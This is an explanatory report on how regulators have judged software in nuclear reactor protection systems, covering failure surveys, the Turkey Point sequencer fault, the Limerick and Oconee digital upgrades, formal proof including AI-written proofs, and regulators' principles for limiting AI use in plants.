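The design that Gilbert describes had twelve of these computers per reactor, so the 288 computer-years would be only 24 reactor-years. If unsafe failures occur independently in each computer, having none in 288 years shows with 99 percent confidence that each computer fails unsafely less than about once in 63 years. But a mistake in the shared program could make all the computers fail together, so the evidence against such a mistake depends on how often the reactors needed to shut down. If each reactor needed to shut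 down once a year, 24 successful shutdowns would show with the same confidence only that the system fails less than about once in every six times it is needed.

The two kinds of equipment also differ in how their faults are found. A technician who tests a stuck relay will find the fault and record an unsafe failure, but a programming mistake goes unrecorded until particular plant conditions trigger it, which may take decades. The Canadian figures are therefore reasonable evidence that the self-checks and external timers dealt safely with broken electronics, but they provide almost no evidence about shared software faults, which were the regulators' main worry.

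### What the surveys of digital failures can and cannot show

Later surveys cover many more plants. Idaho National Laboratory reviewed them for the NRC in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (June 2026). The review summarises counts by NRC staff, EPRI, Brookhaven National Laboratory and the European Clearinghouse, which collects operating experience from nuclear plants. The laboratory added two counts, one from the reports that US plants must file with the NRC and one from an industry database.

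| Survey | Period | Digital events | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC staff | 1990–93 | 79 | 30 software errors, 25 errors at the operator's controls, 15 from electrical interference, 9 random part failures |
| EPRI | 1987–2006 | 322 | 49 in safety systems, 273 elsewhere |
| Brookhaven | 2005–16 | 97 | 18 actual or potential common-cause failures |
| European Clearinghouse | 2013–18 | 25 | About 35 percent arose in design, 16 percent in the requirements |
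| Idaho, reports to the NRC | 2016–23 | 43 | 23 hardware, 20 software |
| Idaho, industry database | 1997–2023 | 636 | 489 involved hardware, 178 software, including 31 that involved both |

EPRI's survey is the most useful for judging the rules on backups. Of the 49 events in safety systems, 27 involved a defect common to redundant channels. None disabled a whole safety system, though EPRI found one software fault that could have. Outside the safety systems, 77 of the 273 events involved a common defect, which the NRC review takes as a sign that the less regulated systems were more vulnerable. But that is 28 percent of events, compared with 55 percent in safety systems. Neither the count nor the share shows which systems were more vulnerable, because safety systems have more identical channels and so more opportunity for a defect to be common.

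EPRI's current collection is larger. *Operational Experience Review and Application* (Castro and Corrales, 2025) describes 2,293 records from 153 sites in 28 countries. About 76 percent of the events did not affect the plant's availability, and 257 records involved a plant trip.

These surveys count failures but not how much digital equipment was in service or how often it had to act, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Between 2016 and 2023, for example, US event reports involving digital equipment rose from five to eight while the total fell from 364 to 144, so the digital share rose from 1.4 to 5.6 percent. Digital equipment may have become less reliable, or plants may have installed more of it.

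The industry database also lists no known cause for 433 of the 489 hardware failures and 109 of the 178 software failures. Rolland and Schneider (2022) explain one reason in *Lessons Learned in PRA Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*. A technician who replaces a part often has to restart the system, and if the restart is what fixed the problem, a software fault gets logged as a hardware failure.

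A regulator who restricts computers in the protection system can still miss a shared fault introduced by a replacement relay, because plants do not always know which equipment contains software. In one event that the European Clearinghouse studied, staff discovered years after installation that the relays controlling emergency diesel generators contained embedded software.

### Turkey Point: a fault in the self-test

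EPRI identified only one potential software failure of a whole safety system, and its description fits the load sequencers at Turkey Point, a two-reactor station in Florida. Starting every emergency pump at once could overload the diesel generators, so a sequencer starts the pumps in timed steps. Turkey Point had four sequencers, two for each reactor, all with the same defect. The owner, Florida Power & Light, installed them in late 1991 and described what went wrong in an event report published as NRC's *Part 21 Report* (1995).

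Each sequencer tested itself about once an hour by simulating a different emergency, and a full cycle of 15 tests and one idle hour took 16 hours. During some tests, an inhibit signal stopped the sequencer from starting real equipment. If a real emergency signal arrived, the sequencer was supposed to abandon the test, clear the inhibit and start the pumps. But in five of the tests, a real signal that arrived 15 seconds or more into the test held in place a latch that the test had set. The sequencer then abandoned the test but kept the inhibit, which blocked the pumps from starting.

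On 3 November 1994, with one reactor at full power and the other shut down for refuelling, technicians tested the emergency systems of the shut-down reactor. One of the running reactor's pumps should also have started but did not. By then the fault had been in the sequencers for about three years.

Four of the five faulty tests blocked the response to an accident at the sequencer's own reactor. The owner therefore estimated the chance that a sequencer would fail to respond to such an accident at 4 hours in 16, or one in four. This estimate applied only if the plant still had outside power, since the sequencer worked correctly if that power failed too. After a large pipe break, the reactor needed at least one of its two low-pressure pumps, and each pump had its own sequencer. The chance that neither pump would have started automatically when needed was one in sixteen if the two test cycles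 ran independently, and one in four if they ran in step.

The designer and an independent verifier had both overlooked how the test logic interacted with the real logic. Validation testing did not reveal the fault either, because nobody had sent in real signals during every self-test. The fault could be exposed only while the self-test was running, and ten demands at random moments during that time would have had about a 94 percent chance of exposing it.

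The operators were the remaining defence, since they could start the pumps by hand. Two days after the discovery, six crews practised on a simulator. With a large break and outside power available, the slowest crew took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to start all the equipment. According to an analysis based on Westinghouse's calculations, they had four minutes before the fuel exceeded its temperature limit, so the owner expected no core damage. That margin is thin, and so soon after the discovery the crews may well have expected the sequencers to fail. In training the previous summer, crews had needed four to five minutes to line everything up, although the injection pumps come early in the procedure.

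The owner switched off the self-test, a safety function, because it had caused a worse problem than the one it solved. The owner also resumed monthly manual tests and had staff check the front panels every eight hours. Suppose a sequencer's electronics fail silently once in 50 years. On average, the sequencer would be out of action about 0.08 percent of the time with monthly tests and about 0.002 percent with a self-test every 16 hours. The self-test could therefore reduce that time by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while its faulty logic made the sequencer unresponsive 25 percent of the time. Turkey Point's experience suggests that removing the extra self-checking code at Darlington, which had looked like a small sacrifice of safety for verifiability, may not have reduced safety at all.

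Turkey Point also shows that a careful review can miss an error. Independent consultants examined the sequencer software and found a second error, which could stop the containment spray pumps from starting automatically if a pressure signal arrived within a particular 60 milliseconds. They did not report a third, which engineers found in June 1995 while checking the corrected software. If an emergency signal arrived between 15.5 and 16 seconds after a loss of outside power, the sequencer sent certain breakers signals to open and close at the same time, and they stayed open. All four sequencers could fail this way together, which would cut power to the fans that cooled two of the diesel generators. The owner estimated that those diesels would run for about 14 minutes before overheating, and the slowest crew had needed eight minutes to restore everything.

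According to the NRC, other suppliers of safety computers replied that their products had no similar errors. This is only mildly reassuring, because an independent verifier had also passed the Turkey Point logic.

### What old equipment costs in safety

Conventional hardware can fail across redundant parts too. In February 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, both breakers that should have released the control rods failed to open on an automatic signal. Operators shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. The same breakers had failed three days earlier without the staff realising it. The failure is a good reason not to assume that conventional hardware is the safe choice, but a computer would not have prevented it, because a digital protection system also needs working breakers.

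Old parts also shut down healthy reactors. An NRC inspection report on Turkey Point (2021) lists a trip caused by a malfunctioning switch on a reactor trip breaker. US reactors had about 340 unplanned trips between 2016 and 2023, and the NRC review attributes 19 of them to digital equipment. The rest include every other kind of equipment failure and human error, so they can't all be blamed on analogue controls. But digital controls were clearly a minor cause of trips in a fleet that had been adding them for decades.

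The engineers who want to replace the old protection systems do not claim that those systems are dangerous. Hunton, England and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade*, say that the systems "have performed their functions admirably" but that the cost of sustaining them is rising rapidly. Rolland and Schneider, who worked for Westinghouse and an owners' group, call analogue systems "simple and reliable". They argue for digital equipment on the grounds of obsolescence, upkeep and its ability to find its own faults while the plant is running.

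A plant that keeps its old system goes without the functions an upgrade would add. At Limerick, the planned upgrade would automatically compare redundant readings, alert operators if the readings differ, and automate some operations now done by hand. These functions probably make some failures less likely or shorter, but none of the studies estimates how many accidents they would prevent. Without such an estimate, a regulator can easily leave them out of its assessment.

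Parts and skills become scarce in any technology. Hinkley Point B, a British gas-cooled station, opened in 1976 with a control and monitoring computer that had 64 kilobytes of memory and loaded new software from paper tape. It was not a protection system. Nuclear Engineering International (2000) reports that the computer was still available more than 99 percent of the time well into the 1990s. By then, spares had to be scavenged and the staff who understood the machine were leaving. Its replacement was intended to last only 15 years, less time than the old computer had been in service. Replacing analogue equipment with digital equipment therefore does not end obsolescence, and may make it recur sooner.

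### How much of the American fleet is still analogue, and why

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the share of US reactors with analogue protection. EPRI's digital engineering users' group, which Castro and Corrales say covers 97 percent of US units, surveys its members on how far they have digitised, but only members can see the results. Anyone compiling a public figure would also have to define "analogue protection", because some American plants have long combined a digital calculator for core conditions with conventional trip logic. Limerick's approval in 2026 was the first of its kind at an operating plant, so replacement on that scale must still be very rare.

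Hunton and colleagues blame much of this on regulatory barriers, which they write "largely precluded" the modernisation of the most important safety systems. Five of the seven authors worked for Constellation, which owns Limerick and needed the regulator's approval for its upgrade, so they had a stake in the question but also direct experience of the process. They also say that collaboration with the NRC had largely removed the barriers by 2023, but that utilities still held back because none wanted to go first. Some of that reluctance is a legacy of regulation, since utilities feared the approval process itself, and the rest concerned money.

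American utilities did install digital controls where they needed less approval, and these account for most of the events in EPRI's survey. This supports the view that regulation held back the protection systems, but utilities also had a stronger commercial reason to modernise turbine and feedwater controls, which affect a plant's output every day. Welbourne counts 20 French reactors with computerised protection, but France also had the advantage of building the computers into new plants, where there was no working equipment to remove.

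Regulation clearly delayed some upgrades, but the evidence does not support putting a percentage on its effect. What other utilities do in the years after Limerick's approval should help show how much regulation mattered. If they follow quickly, fear of the approval process was probably the main obstacle, and if they do not, the expected savings were probably too small.

### What an upgrade costs and saves

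*I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) presents figures from an Idaho National Laboratory business case for Limerick's two reactors. The project would have a capital cost of $70 million to $120 million and directly save more than $4 million a year, mostly on staff, overtime and parts. It would pay for itself in 12 to 15 years and have a net present value of $50 million to $80 million. Constellation labels these numbers as illustrative, so they are not the actual costs of the upgrade.

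Direct savings of $4 million a year are too small to explain the 12-year payback period. At that rate, even a $70 million project would take more than 17 years to repay. Repaying it in 12 would require the savings to grow by about 7 percent a year, or the owner to gain in other ways. Schumacher lists some possible explanations, including avoiding price increases for scarce parts and saving 6,000 hours of staff time. The business case therefore depends heavily on how fast the cost of keeping the old equipment rises.

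If a utility borrows at 7 percent, postponing a $70 million upgrade for a year avoids $4.9 million in interest, more than the $4 million in direct savings it gives up, so a regulator who holds up the upgrade may at first cost the owner very little. The cost grows as spare parts run out, and a long delay can become expensive even though no single year of it looked unreasonable.

Hunton and colleagues claim that financial pressure, labour-intensive operation and analogue technology together forced some nuclear plants to close early. If so, the account should include whatever replaced their electricity. But they do not separate the effect of analogue controls from that of low electricity prices, and savings of a few million dollars a year would keep open only a plant that was already close to breaking even.

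The main contract for the computer replacement at Hinkley Point B was worth about £15 million, and the owner spent at least £10 million more on databases and related work. Between 40 and 50 people worked for four years on the database alone. Preliminary work began in 1991, and the reactors switched to the new system in the summer of 1999. The regulator could have stopped the project at several points but never did. A more obvious cause of delay was that the original supplier went into liquidation a month after receiving the contract. The case is a reason not to blame the regulator for every late nuclear computer, though a protection system would have faced much closer scrutiny.

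### Did the restrictions prevent accidents?

No reactor accident is known to have resulted from a software fault in a protection system. The restrictions may have prevented such accidents, or the software may have been good enough without them. Either way, we would expect a clean record in plants that operated under the restrictions, however long it lasted, so we can only tell which explanation is right with evidence from software that was not restricted.

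Even then, the number of demands has to be large. Suppose the supporter thinks an unrestricted computer would fail on one demand in 1,000, and the critic thinks one in 10,000. For 100 demands on unrestricted computers, the supporter would put the chance of no failures at 90 percent and the critic at 99 percent, so a clean record would hardly favour either estimate. For 3,000 demands, the chances would be 5 and 74 percent, and a clean record would strongly favour the critic's estimate.

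France comes closest to providing a comparison between countries. Welbourne reports 100 plant-years of successful operation there with computerised protection and a second computer-based system as backup. Assuming one demand per plant per year, this is the 100-demand case. The French plants were also restricted, because their developers broadly followed the international standard for safety software.

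Less critical systems inside the same plants provide better evidence. In EPRI's survey, digital feedwater controls had actual common-cause failures, while safety systems had none that disabled a whole system. This would be expected if strict rules work, but feedwater controls also run continuously and do a more complicated job, so they have far more opportunities to fail. A fair comparison would match systems of similar size and count failures per demand.

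Engineers could also test the restrictions directly if they kept the version of a program from before the regulator's checks. Welbourne says the Darlington shutdown system completed about 10,000 trips in response to randomly generated plant conditions. If the uncorrected program failed several times under the same conditions, the inspection would have removed faults that mattered. If it also passed every time, engineers could conclude with 99 percent confidence that it failed on less than about one demand in 2,200. Rarer faults could still have justified the inspection, so a much longer run would be better.

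The most direct evidence about backups would be a log of every time a backup acted because the main computer had not. The log could include tests as well as real emergencies, provided the tests exercise the whole system, as the one at Turkey Point did. It should also count false trips caused by the backup itself. The NRC has warned plants of a time-delay error in one backup system, the equipment at Indian Point 3 meant to limit the damage if the reactor fails to trip.

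EPRI plans to add some of the missing information to its collection, including failures on demand, types of software fault and whether each event was preventable. To compare plants under different rules, it would also need to record how many digital systems each plant has, how often they have to act and how thoroughly they were checked before entering service.

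## Set the evidence that will lift a restriction

Regulators have relaxed restrictions on digital protection systems without a measured failure rate for the software. Canada's freeze on the Darlington program ended with a redesign that reviewers could prove in pieces. The NRC changed its rules on backups in 2023, and in 2026 it approved a digital protection system for the Limerick plant based on testing, some mathematical proof and the plant's ability to withstand a computer failure.

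Operating experience alone would have taken too long to provide the evidence. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands for a shutdown, the software would have to meet 46,000 demands without failing. If a hundred reactors ran identical software and each had to shut down once a year, that would take 460 years.

### Logic small enough to test completely

Statistical testing samples the situations a program may encounter, but if the logic is small enough, testers can try every one. For example, a circuit might trip the reactor when at least two of four channels call for it. Four on/off inputs have 16 combinations, and the circuit should trip on 11 of them. If the circuit has no memory and the tester knows the right output for each combination, checking all 16 removes the need to estimate a failure probability.

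Each additional on/off input doubles the number of cases. Each bit of memory does too, because the same input can produce a different output depending on what the circuit has stored. A circuit with n bits of input and m bits of memory therefore has 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ cases.

| What the logic handles | Bits | Cases | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-out-of-four vote | 4 | 16 | Under a second |
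| One 12-bit sensor reading | 12 | 4,096 | 4 seconds |
| Two readings | 24 | 17 million | 4.7 hours |
| Two readings and the previous value of each | 48 | 280 trillion | 8,900 years |

A designer can make the 48-bit case practical to test by giving each reading its own circuit. The two 24-bit circuits need 34 million tests in total, which take about nine hours. But the designer loses a useful check, because separate circuits cannot compare the two readings to spot a failed sensor. Someone must also show that nothing connects the circuits.

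The NRC considers that nobody can fully test digital safety equipment or predict every way it might fail, except in a few "very simple designs".

### Chips that run no program

Some suppliers replace the processor with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic gates a designer connects by loading a configuration. The chip can work without an operating system or a list of instructions, which avoids two of the software failures on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' 2022 list, processor lock-ups and missed deadlines.

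Design mistakes remain possible. Engineers describe the circuit in a language much like a programming language, and software tools turn the description into connections. If the description is wrong, every chip has the same fault, so the NRC's guidance treats this kind of logic as software.

Approval does not guarantee quick adoption either. Mirion (2026), which sells a protection platform built from these chips, reports that development began in 2010 and that the NRC approved the platform in 2017. It lists 2026 as the year the first system for an operating plant ships, to Oconee in South Carolina.

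### Let a computer search the plant logic

Model checking can cover far more cases than testing because a program examines a model of the logic instead of running the equipment. An engineer writes a rule that must always hold, and the program checks every state the model can reach. If a state breaks the rule, the program lists the steps that led to it.

This method would have suited the sequencer fault at Turkey Point, where a self-test could stop emergency pumps from starting. In a simplified model, three things can be on or off: a real emergency signal, a latch that marks a test in progress, and an inhibit that blocks the pumps during a test. The inhibit must go off when a real signal arrives. Starting a test turns on the latch and the inhibit. If a real signal then arrives, it holds the latch on and the latch holds the inhibit on, so the inhibit never goes off, which breaks the rule. The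 model has only eight states, so the program would try this sequence even if no engineer had thought of it.

VTT, Finland's state research centre, has checked the control logic of Finnish nuclear plants in this way since 2008, partly for the regulator, STUK. Its engineers have found design errors that earlier reviews missed. The method suits plant logic because designers draw the logic as diagrams of standard blocks, such as votes, timers and latches, and engineers can translate these diagrams into a model fairly directly.

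The number of possible states still doubles with each added bit of memory, so engineers may have to check a large system in parts or simplify its sensor readings. The search also checks only the rules that someone wrote down, and a correct diagram does not guarantee that the installed computer follows it.

### Prove what a control program does

A proof can cover a range of values too large to search. Suppose a program smooths a noisy pressure signal by adding three-quarters of its previous average to one-quarter of the new reading. Engineers want to prove that the average never leaves the sensor's range of 0 to 20 megapascals. The new average always lies between the old average and the new reading, so if both are in the range, the new average is too. If the starting average is in the range, the average will therefore stay there for every possible sequence of readings in that range, however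 long the program runs.

The proof does not show that the filter is fast enough. If the pressure jumps from 9 to 11 megapascals and the setpoint is 10, the average rises to 9.5, 9.88 and then 10.16, so the program trips on the third cycle. Engineers need a separate safety analysis to decide whether that is soon enough. Like Darlington's tables, the proof also does not account for rounding.

### Agree on the evidence early, and in proportion

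Better proof lifts a restriction only if the regulator will accept it. At Darlington, the utility wrote the program before it and the regulator agreed on what evidence would count. American suppliers can now ask the NRC to review a general-purpose platform before a plant orders it. A plant that chooses an approved platform must then show that it meets the conditions of the approval and that its own design is sound.

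The NRC also asks for less evidence where a failure would matter less. Its guidance sorts equipment into three groups and requires a full assessment of shared faults for protection systems. The chiller that cools the control room is also safety equipment, but a less rigorous assessment is enough because, if it fails, staff have other ways to control the temperature and can shut the reactor down. For equipment that contributes little to safety, the owner may need only an analysis of what happens if it fails. If the owner connects such equipment to a protection system, the NRC assesses the combination by its most important part, so the lighter requirement no longer applies.

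### The American rule change of 2022 and 2023

In August 2022 the NRC's staff proposed letting applicants make a risk-based case instead of always adding the diverse backup that the 1993 policy required. The commissioners approved the change, with edits, in May 2023.

An applicant who takes this route does not have to show how reliable the software is. Suppose an accident that requires the protection system happens once in two million years. If the applicant assumes that the computer always fails, the unprotected accident happens just as often. The NRC generally treats an increase in core-damage frequency of less than one per million years as very small, so the applicant could argue that a second automatic system is unnecessary.

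Permission therefore did not depend on measured software reliability. Dorman had conceded that there was too little experience to establish it. The staff promised to tell the commissioners if future experience changed that, but did not say how much experience would be enough. So an applicant who hopes to rely on measured reliability has no target to work towards.

The Nuclear Energy Institute complained that draft guidance pushed applicants towards assuming that failure was certain or nearly certain. Combined with fire models that are already pessimistic, this could distort the results. NRC staff disagreed in *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, again citing the lack of experience. The institute was right that such an assumption can make a plant look more dangerous than it is, but neither side had the evidence needed to support a lower figure.

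The commissioners went further than their staff, who had refused to relax the rule on independent manual controls. The final policy, which Veil issued in July 2023, lets an applicant propose a different approach if the plant has a comparable level of safety.

### What the NRC approved at Limerick

Constellation, which owns Limerick's two boiling-water reactors, will replace analogue controls in six safety systems with one digital protection system for each reactor. Among other jobs, these controls trip the reactor, seal off pipes and start emergency cooling. NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) contains the licence amendments and the staff's evaluation. The new systems use processors from Westinghouse's Common Q platform, which the NRC had already reviewed.

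The automatic backup is a second computer system on a different platform, Ovation, which also runs ordinary plant controls. Operators also have buttons wired directly to the trip circuits, so they can shut the reactor down without using any of the protection system's software.

Following the 1993 policy, Constellation's analysis assumed that the Common Q equipment failed completely, then worked through the plant's list of accidents. Twelve events did not require the protection system. For about two dozen others, including pipe breaks, independent automatic controls and displays were sufficient. In one event, a feedwater controller stuck at maximum, operators would also have to work individual relief valves by hand. The analysis never relied on operators to act in the first ten minutes. The main computer qualified because the plant could survive its failure, so Constellation did not need the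 new risk-based argument.

### The module that both computers share

Both computers send commands to pumps and valves through the same interface modules, which prioritize the commands. A design fault in the modules could therefore disable the protection system and its backup together. Operators in the control room would also lose the use of those pumps and valves. The reactor could still shut down, because the trip circuits are separate, but the fuel would need cooling afterwards.

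Each module contains an FPGA. Constellation called the module simple and argued that it had no hidden design defect. The NRC staff considered its functions, internal states and lines of code, and reviewed it as a complex device. Constellation offered five main kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it supported | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the chip's logic in 2015 | Most required functions worked | Simulation could test some requirements only partly, and others not at all |
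| Further simulation in 2025 | No combination of simulated inputs revealed a defect | The test cases omitted some inputs to the chip |
| A formal verification tool | Translating the logic into a circuit layout had added no new logic errors | Nobody had tested the physical chip for hidden defects using unexpected inputs |
| Tests of the assembled equipment | The module responded correctly to expected commands | These tests were not designed to find hidden defects |
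| Analysis of component failures | Engineers knew the effect of each single failure | A design mistake could affect every module at once |

Constellation said the 2025 simulation covered "every combination of inputs", but the staff found that it had left some out. This shows how much an exhaustive test depends on the list of inputs.

The staff concluded that this evidence had substantially reduced the likelihood of a shared fault, but gave no figure. They also relied on alarms and operators. Alarms should reveal a broken module promptly, but a design fault might appear only during an accident, when the modules had to work. Operators would then learn that the equipment had not carried out a command and would have to respond, in some cases from outside the control room.

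This protects less well than a backup with its own connection to the pumps. The decision is still defensible because the formal check, the simulations and the operators compensate for some of each other's weaknesses, but nobody can calculate how much risk remains.

### Approval before the tests were finished

Constellation applied on 26 September 2022, and the NRC approved the upgrade 39 months later, on 2 January 2026. The company sent thirty supplements to its application, ten of them in 2025. It was still corresponding with the NRC about the interface module that year, which probably accounts for much of the final year of the review. NRC inspectors also visited Westinghouse four times in 2025 to examine its work on the project.

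The NRC used a streamlined procedure, which Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) presents as a way past earlier regulatory barriers. When the NRC gave its approval, Westinghouse had not finished factory tests of the whole system. Tests for electromagnetic interference had produced 68 anomalies, and the production hardware differed from the test samples in 51 ways that needed further evaluation. The licence requires Constellation to complete the outstanding hardware tests before each reactor restarts with the new system.

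This order helps the owner, who learns whether the regulator accepts the design before paying for all the equipment and testing. But if a test fails late, the owner may have a reactor waiting to restart, and each day of delay will be expensive.

The NRC also let Constellation drop several routine tests because the new system checks itself. Turkey Point's owner had done the opposite after its self-test proved faulty. The NRC had reviewed the self-checks in Limerick's platform, but dropping the tests makes safety depend more on that review having caught any similar fault.

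### How Limerick differs from Oconee

Sixteen years earlier, the NRC had approved a digital protection system for Oconee's three reactors. Duke Energy had applied in January 2008 to replace the 1970s analogue controls for reactor protection and emergency safeguards. The new system used Teleperm XS, the platform later adopted for Hinkley Point C's main protection system. In POWER's *Note on the Oconee Top Plant*, an NRC spokesman called the Oconee system the first complete integrated digital system of its kind at a US commercial plant.

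The NRC counts Limerick as a first because one digital system replaces several analogue ones. Oconee's upgrade also covered both protection and safeguards, so Limerick differs mainly in scale. Limerick's system takes over controls from six safety systems, and Constellation is moving a seventh to equipment outside the safety class.

Limerick's streamlined review was not faster than Oconee's. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Oconee's formal review took two years and involved 142 document submissions, and that licensing took more than five years including earlier work. The American Nuclear Society describes "many prolonged discussions" between Duke, the supplier Areva and the NRC. Other utilities evidently did not see Oconee's approval as a reason to follow quickly.

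Cost may have deterred them too. Constellation (2026) puts Limerick's modernisation at $167 million, about 40 percent above the top of the range in Schumacher's illustrative business case, though the two figures may not cover the same work. At $167 million, direct savings of $4 million a year would take more than 40 years to repay the investment.

### When an AI model writes the proof

Mathematical proof has played a limited part in these approvals, partly because it has taken so much work. The usual benchmark is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that shares a computer's resources among other programs). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. That is about 435 lines of code per person-year, close to the 400 the independent checkers managed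 at Sizewell B.

AI models are now reducing this cost. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported on an early trial in which Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to guide it. By October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem had used its model Claude to write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude had first patched bugs in some of them, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026).

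An assessor does not have to trust the model that wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small checking program will reject any invalid proof, so the model can try again. But the assessor still has to read the statement being proved, because the checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Comparing 123 libraries with seL4's 20 person-years exaggerates the progress, because the new proofs cover narrower properties. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not show that the library gives the right answers.

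The limit on input size would matter little for a protection system, since the program reads a fixed number of sensors on each cycle. The narrowness of the property would matter more. Turkey Point's sequencers followed faulty logic exactly as written, without crashing. To catch that fault, somebody would have had to specify that a real emergency signal must always override a test.

Proofs that took less work would help most when an operator wants to change a program. If a model could update the proofs overnight, the operator could correct known faults and the regulator would have less reason for a freeze like Darlington's. Regulators could also commission their own proofs of a supplier's code and rely less on the supplier's evidence.

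The specification would still need people who understand the reactor. If Welbourne's informal reports are right that requirements cause about as many defects as programming, a perfect proof of the code would remove only about half of the defects. The proof would also not cover the equipment around the code. At Limerick, the NRC accepted a formal check of the chip's circuit layout, but still asked how operators would cool the reactor if every interface module failed.

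## Restrict AI inside nuclear plants: what regulators now accept

An assessor can check a program that an AI model has written, because somebody can specify what the program should do. Checking is much harder when the trained model itself becomes part of the plant, because nobody has written down the right output for every input. In 1998 Littlewood and colleagues, the British study group, advised against using neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training instead of from written rules, in high-integrity systems. The group thought that complex or novel software might justify only weak reliability claims, and a neural network was both. The industry has stayed within that advice. In April 2024 ONR reported that nobody in Britain's civil nuclear sector had yet used AI to deliver a critical safety or security function.

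### Why the usual evidence runs out

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR by the safety consultancy Adelard, explains why a trained model does badly on both parts of ONR's procedure, production excellence and independent checking. Analysts at Sizewell B could compare the code with its design documents, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data, which may differ from what the designers intended without their noticing. If testers find an error, engineers have to change the data or retrain the model. That can alter its answers to every other input, so they must also repeat the earlier tests.

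Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software. It adds that if engineers could specify the right output for every input, they could probably do the job without AI.

Statistical testing still works for a trained model if the tests are realistic and someone knows the right answers. A model that reads weld images may meet these conditions, but one that has to interpret any combination of plant readings probably will not.

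### Sort uses by consequence and autonomy

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States set out joint principles, which are not binding. They sort uses by how much a failure would matter and how far the AI acts without people:

| | People can check the output before acting on it | The AI acts, or people have too little time to check |
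|---|---|---|
| **Failure matters little to safety** | The owner has the most freedom | The owner must keep the model up to date and watch for declining performance |
| **Failure could matter a great deal** | The owner needs a robust way to check every output | The AI must work properly, or sturdier equipment must cope when it does not |

A tool that helps engineers design or maintain safety systems belongs in the bottom left, and an AI-optimised protection algorithm in the bottom right.

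The three regulators also advise owners to surround the AI with conventional equipment that limits what it can receive and what it can do. Their reason is that no method exists to quantify an AI component's probability of failure. The safety case can then rely on the conventional equipment. It would give the AI almost no credit, less than the limited credit the regulator gave the computer at Sizewell B.

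### One detector, changed a feature at a time

Suppose a model monitors a pump's temperature, vibration and flow, and alerts operators when the pattern is unusual. The pump has no safety role, its conventional alarms stay in place, and operators have hours to investigate. If the model misses a fault, the plant is no worse off than it would be without the model. The owner mainly needs evidence that the training data resembles the plant, that false alarms are rare enough for staff to keep paying attention, and that somebody will notice if the model gets worse as the pump ages.

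Each row below adds one change and keeps the earlier ones:

| Change | What could now go wrong | Evidence the owner now needs |
|---|---|---|
| Managers cut routine maintenance when the model reports a healthy pump | Missed faults shut the plant down more often | The effect on how often the protection system has to act |
| The pump supplies emergency cooling | A fault stays hidden until an accident | An independent check, such as regular test runs |
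| Operators have two minutes to respond | They follow the advice without checking it | Automatic protection that works without the model |
| The model sets the pump's speed itself | It chooses a harmful speed or keeps changing it | Proof that a conventional limiter keeps the speed, and its rate of change, within a safe range |
| The model can hold back a reactor trip | One wrong judgement blocks a safety function | A failure probability for the model, which nobody can supply |

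The three regulators give an example like the first row, in which an AI system recommends less maintenance on a turbine. If the reactor then has to trip twice a year instead of once, unprotected accidents from that cause become twice as likely, even though the protection system has not changed.

Advice from a model can also make operators less watchful. Suppose operators working alone notice 80 of every 100 developing faults, and the model detects 90. If their misses are independent, both will miss only two. If the operators come to rely on the model and stop looking, ten faults will be missed. That is still fewer than the 20 missed without the model, but five times as many as in a safety case based on independence.

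The fourth row shows that more autonomy does not always make the safety case harder. If every speed the limiter allows is safe, engineers can concentrate on proving that the limiter works, and it is a conventional device. An adviser with no such limits may be harder to justify, because its advice could lead operators to do almost anything.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) examined a detector of this kind in RegLab, an exercise in which regulators, operators and technologists worked through a mock safety case. About 30 people attended a workshop in Toronto in October 2025, according to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants thought the detector could reveal problems earlier, improve safety margins and cut costs. When they considered using it to justify running a plant closer to its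 operating limits, they insisted on diverse and redundant barriers.

The participants also decided that being able to explain the AI's output would not be enough for high-consequence uses. This is sensible, because an explanation may help an operator judge an alarm but cannot help if the model never raised one. They suggested checking the model's output against fixed rules or a physics model, and preventing the AI from operating outside the conditions it was trained on. They saw significant value in AI monitoring but considered its technical justification an unsolved problem.

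### Welds and waste in the British sandbox

British regulators first tried a sandbox for AI in 2023 and found little established good practice to judge AI against, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) led a second sandbox from September 2025 to March 2026 and published the results as *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026). This sandbox consisted of workshops and mock assurance cases, not trials in a working plant. Participants considered only models that perform one task and stop learning before they enter service.

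One use was inspecting X-ray images of welds, which interested Hinkley Point C and Rolls-Royce Submarines. One model would detect defects, and a second would identify which of them needed action. A radiographer would review every film the AI flagged as having an actionable defect, but only a sample of the rest. The target is the current industry standard of detecting 90 percent of actionable defects with 95 percent confidence.

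This claim is modest and needs few tests. Finding all of 29 randomly chosen defects would support it, whereas a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands would need about 30,000 successful tests at the same confidence. But both models have to be right. If each independently caught 90 percent of defects, both would be right on only 81 percent, so each would need to catch about 95 percent for both to be right on 90 percent.

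The developers may struggle to find enough real defects to test with because most nuclear welds are sound. They also trained and tested the models without any images of sound welds, so those tests cannot show how often the AI would wrongly flag one.

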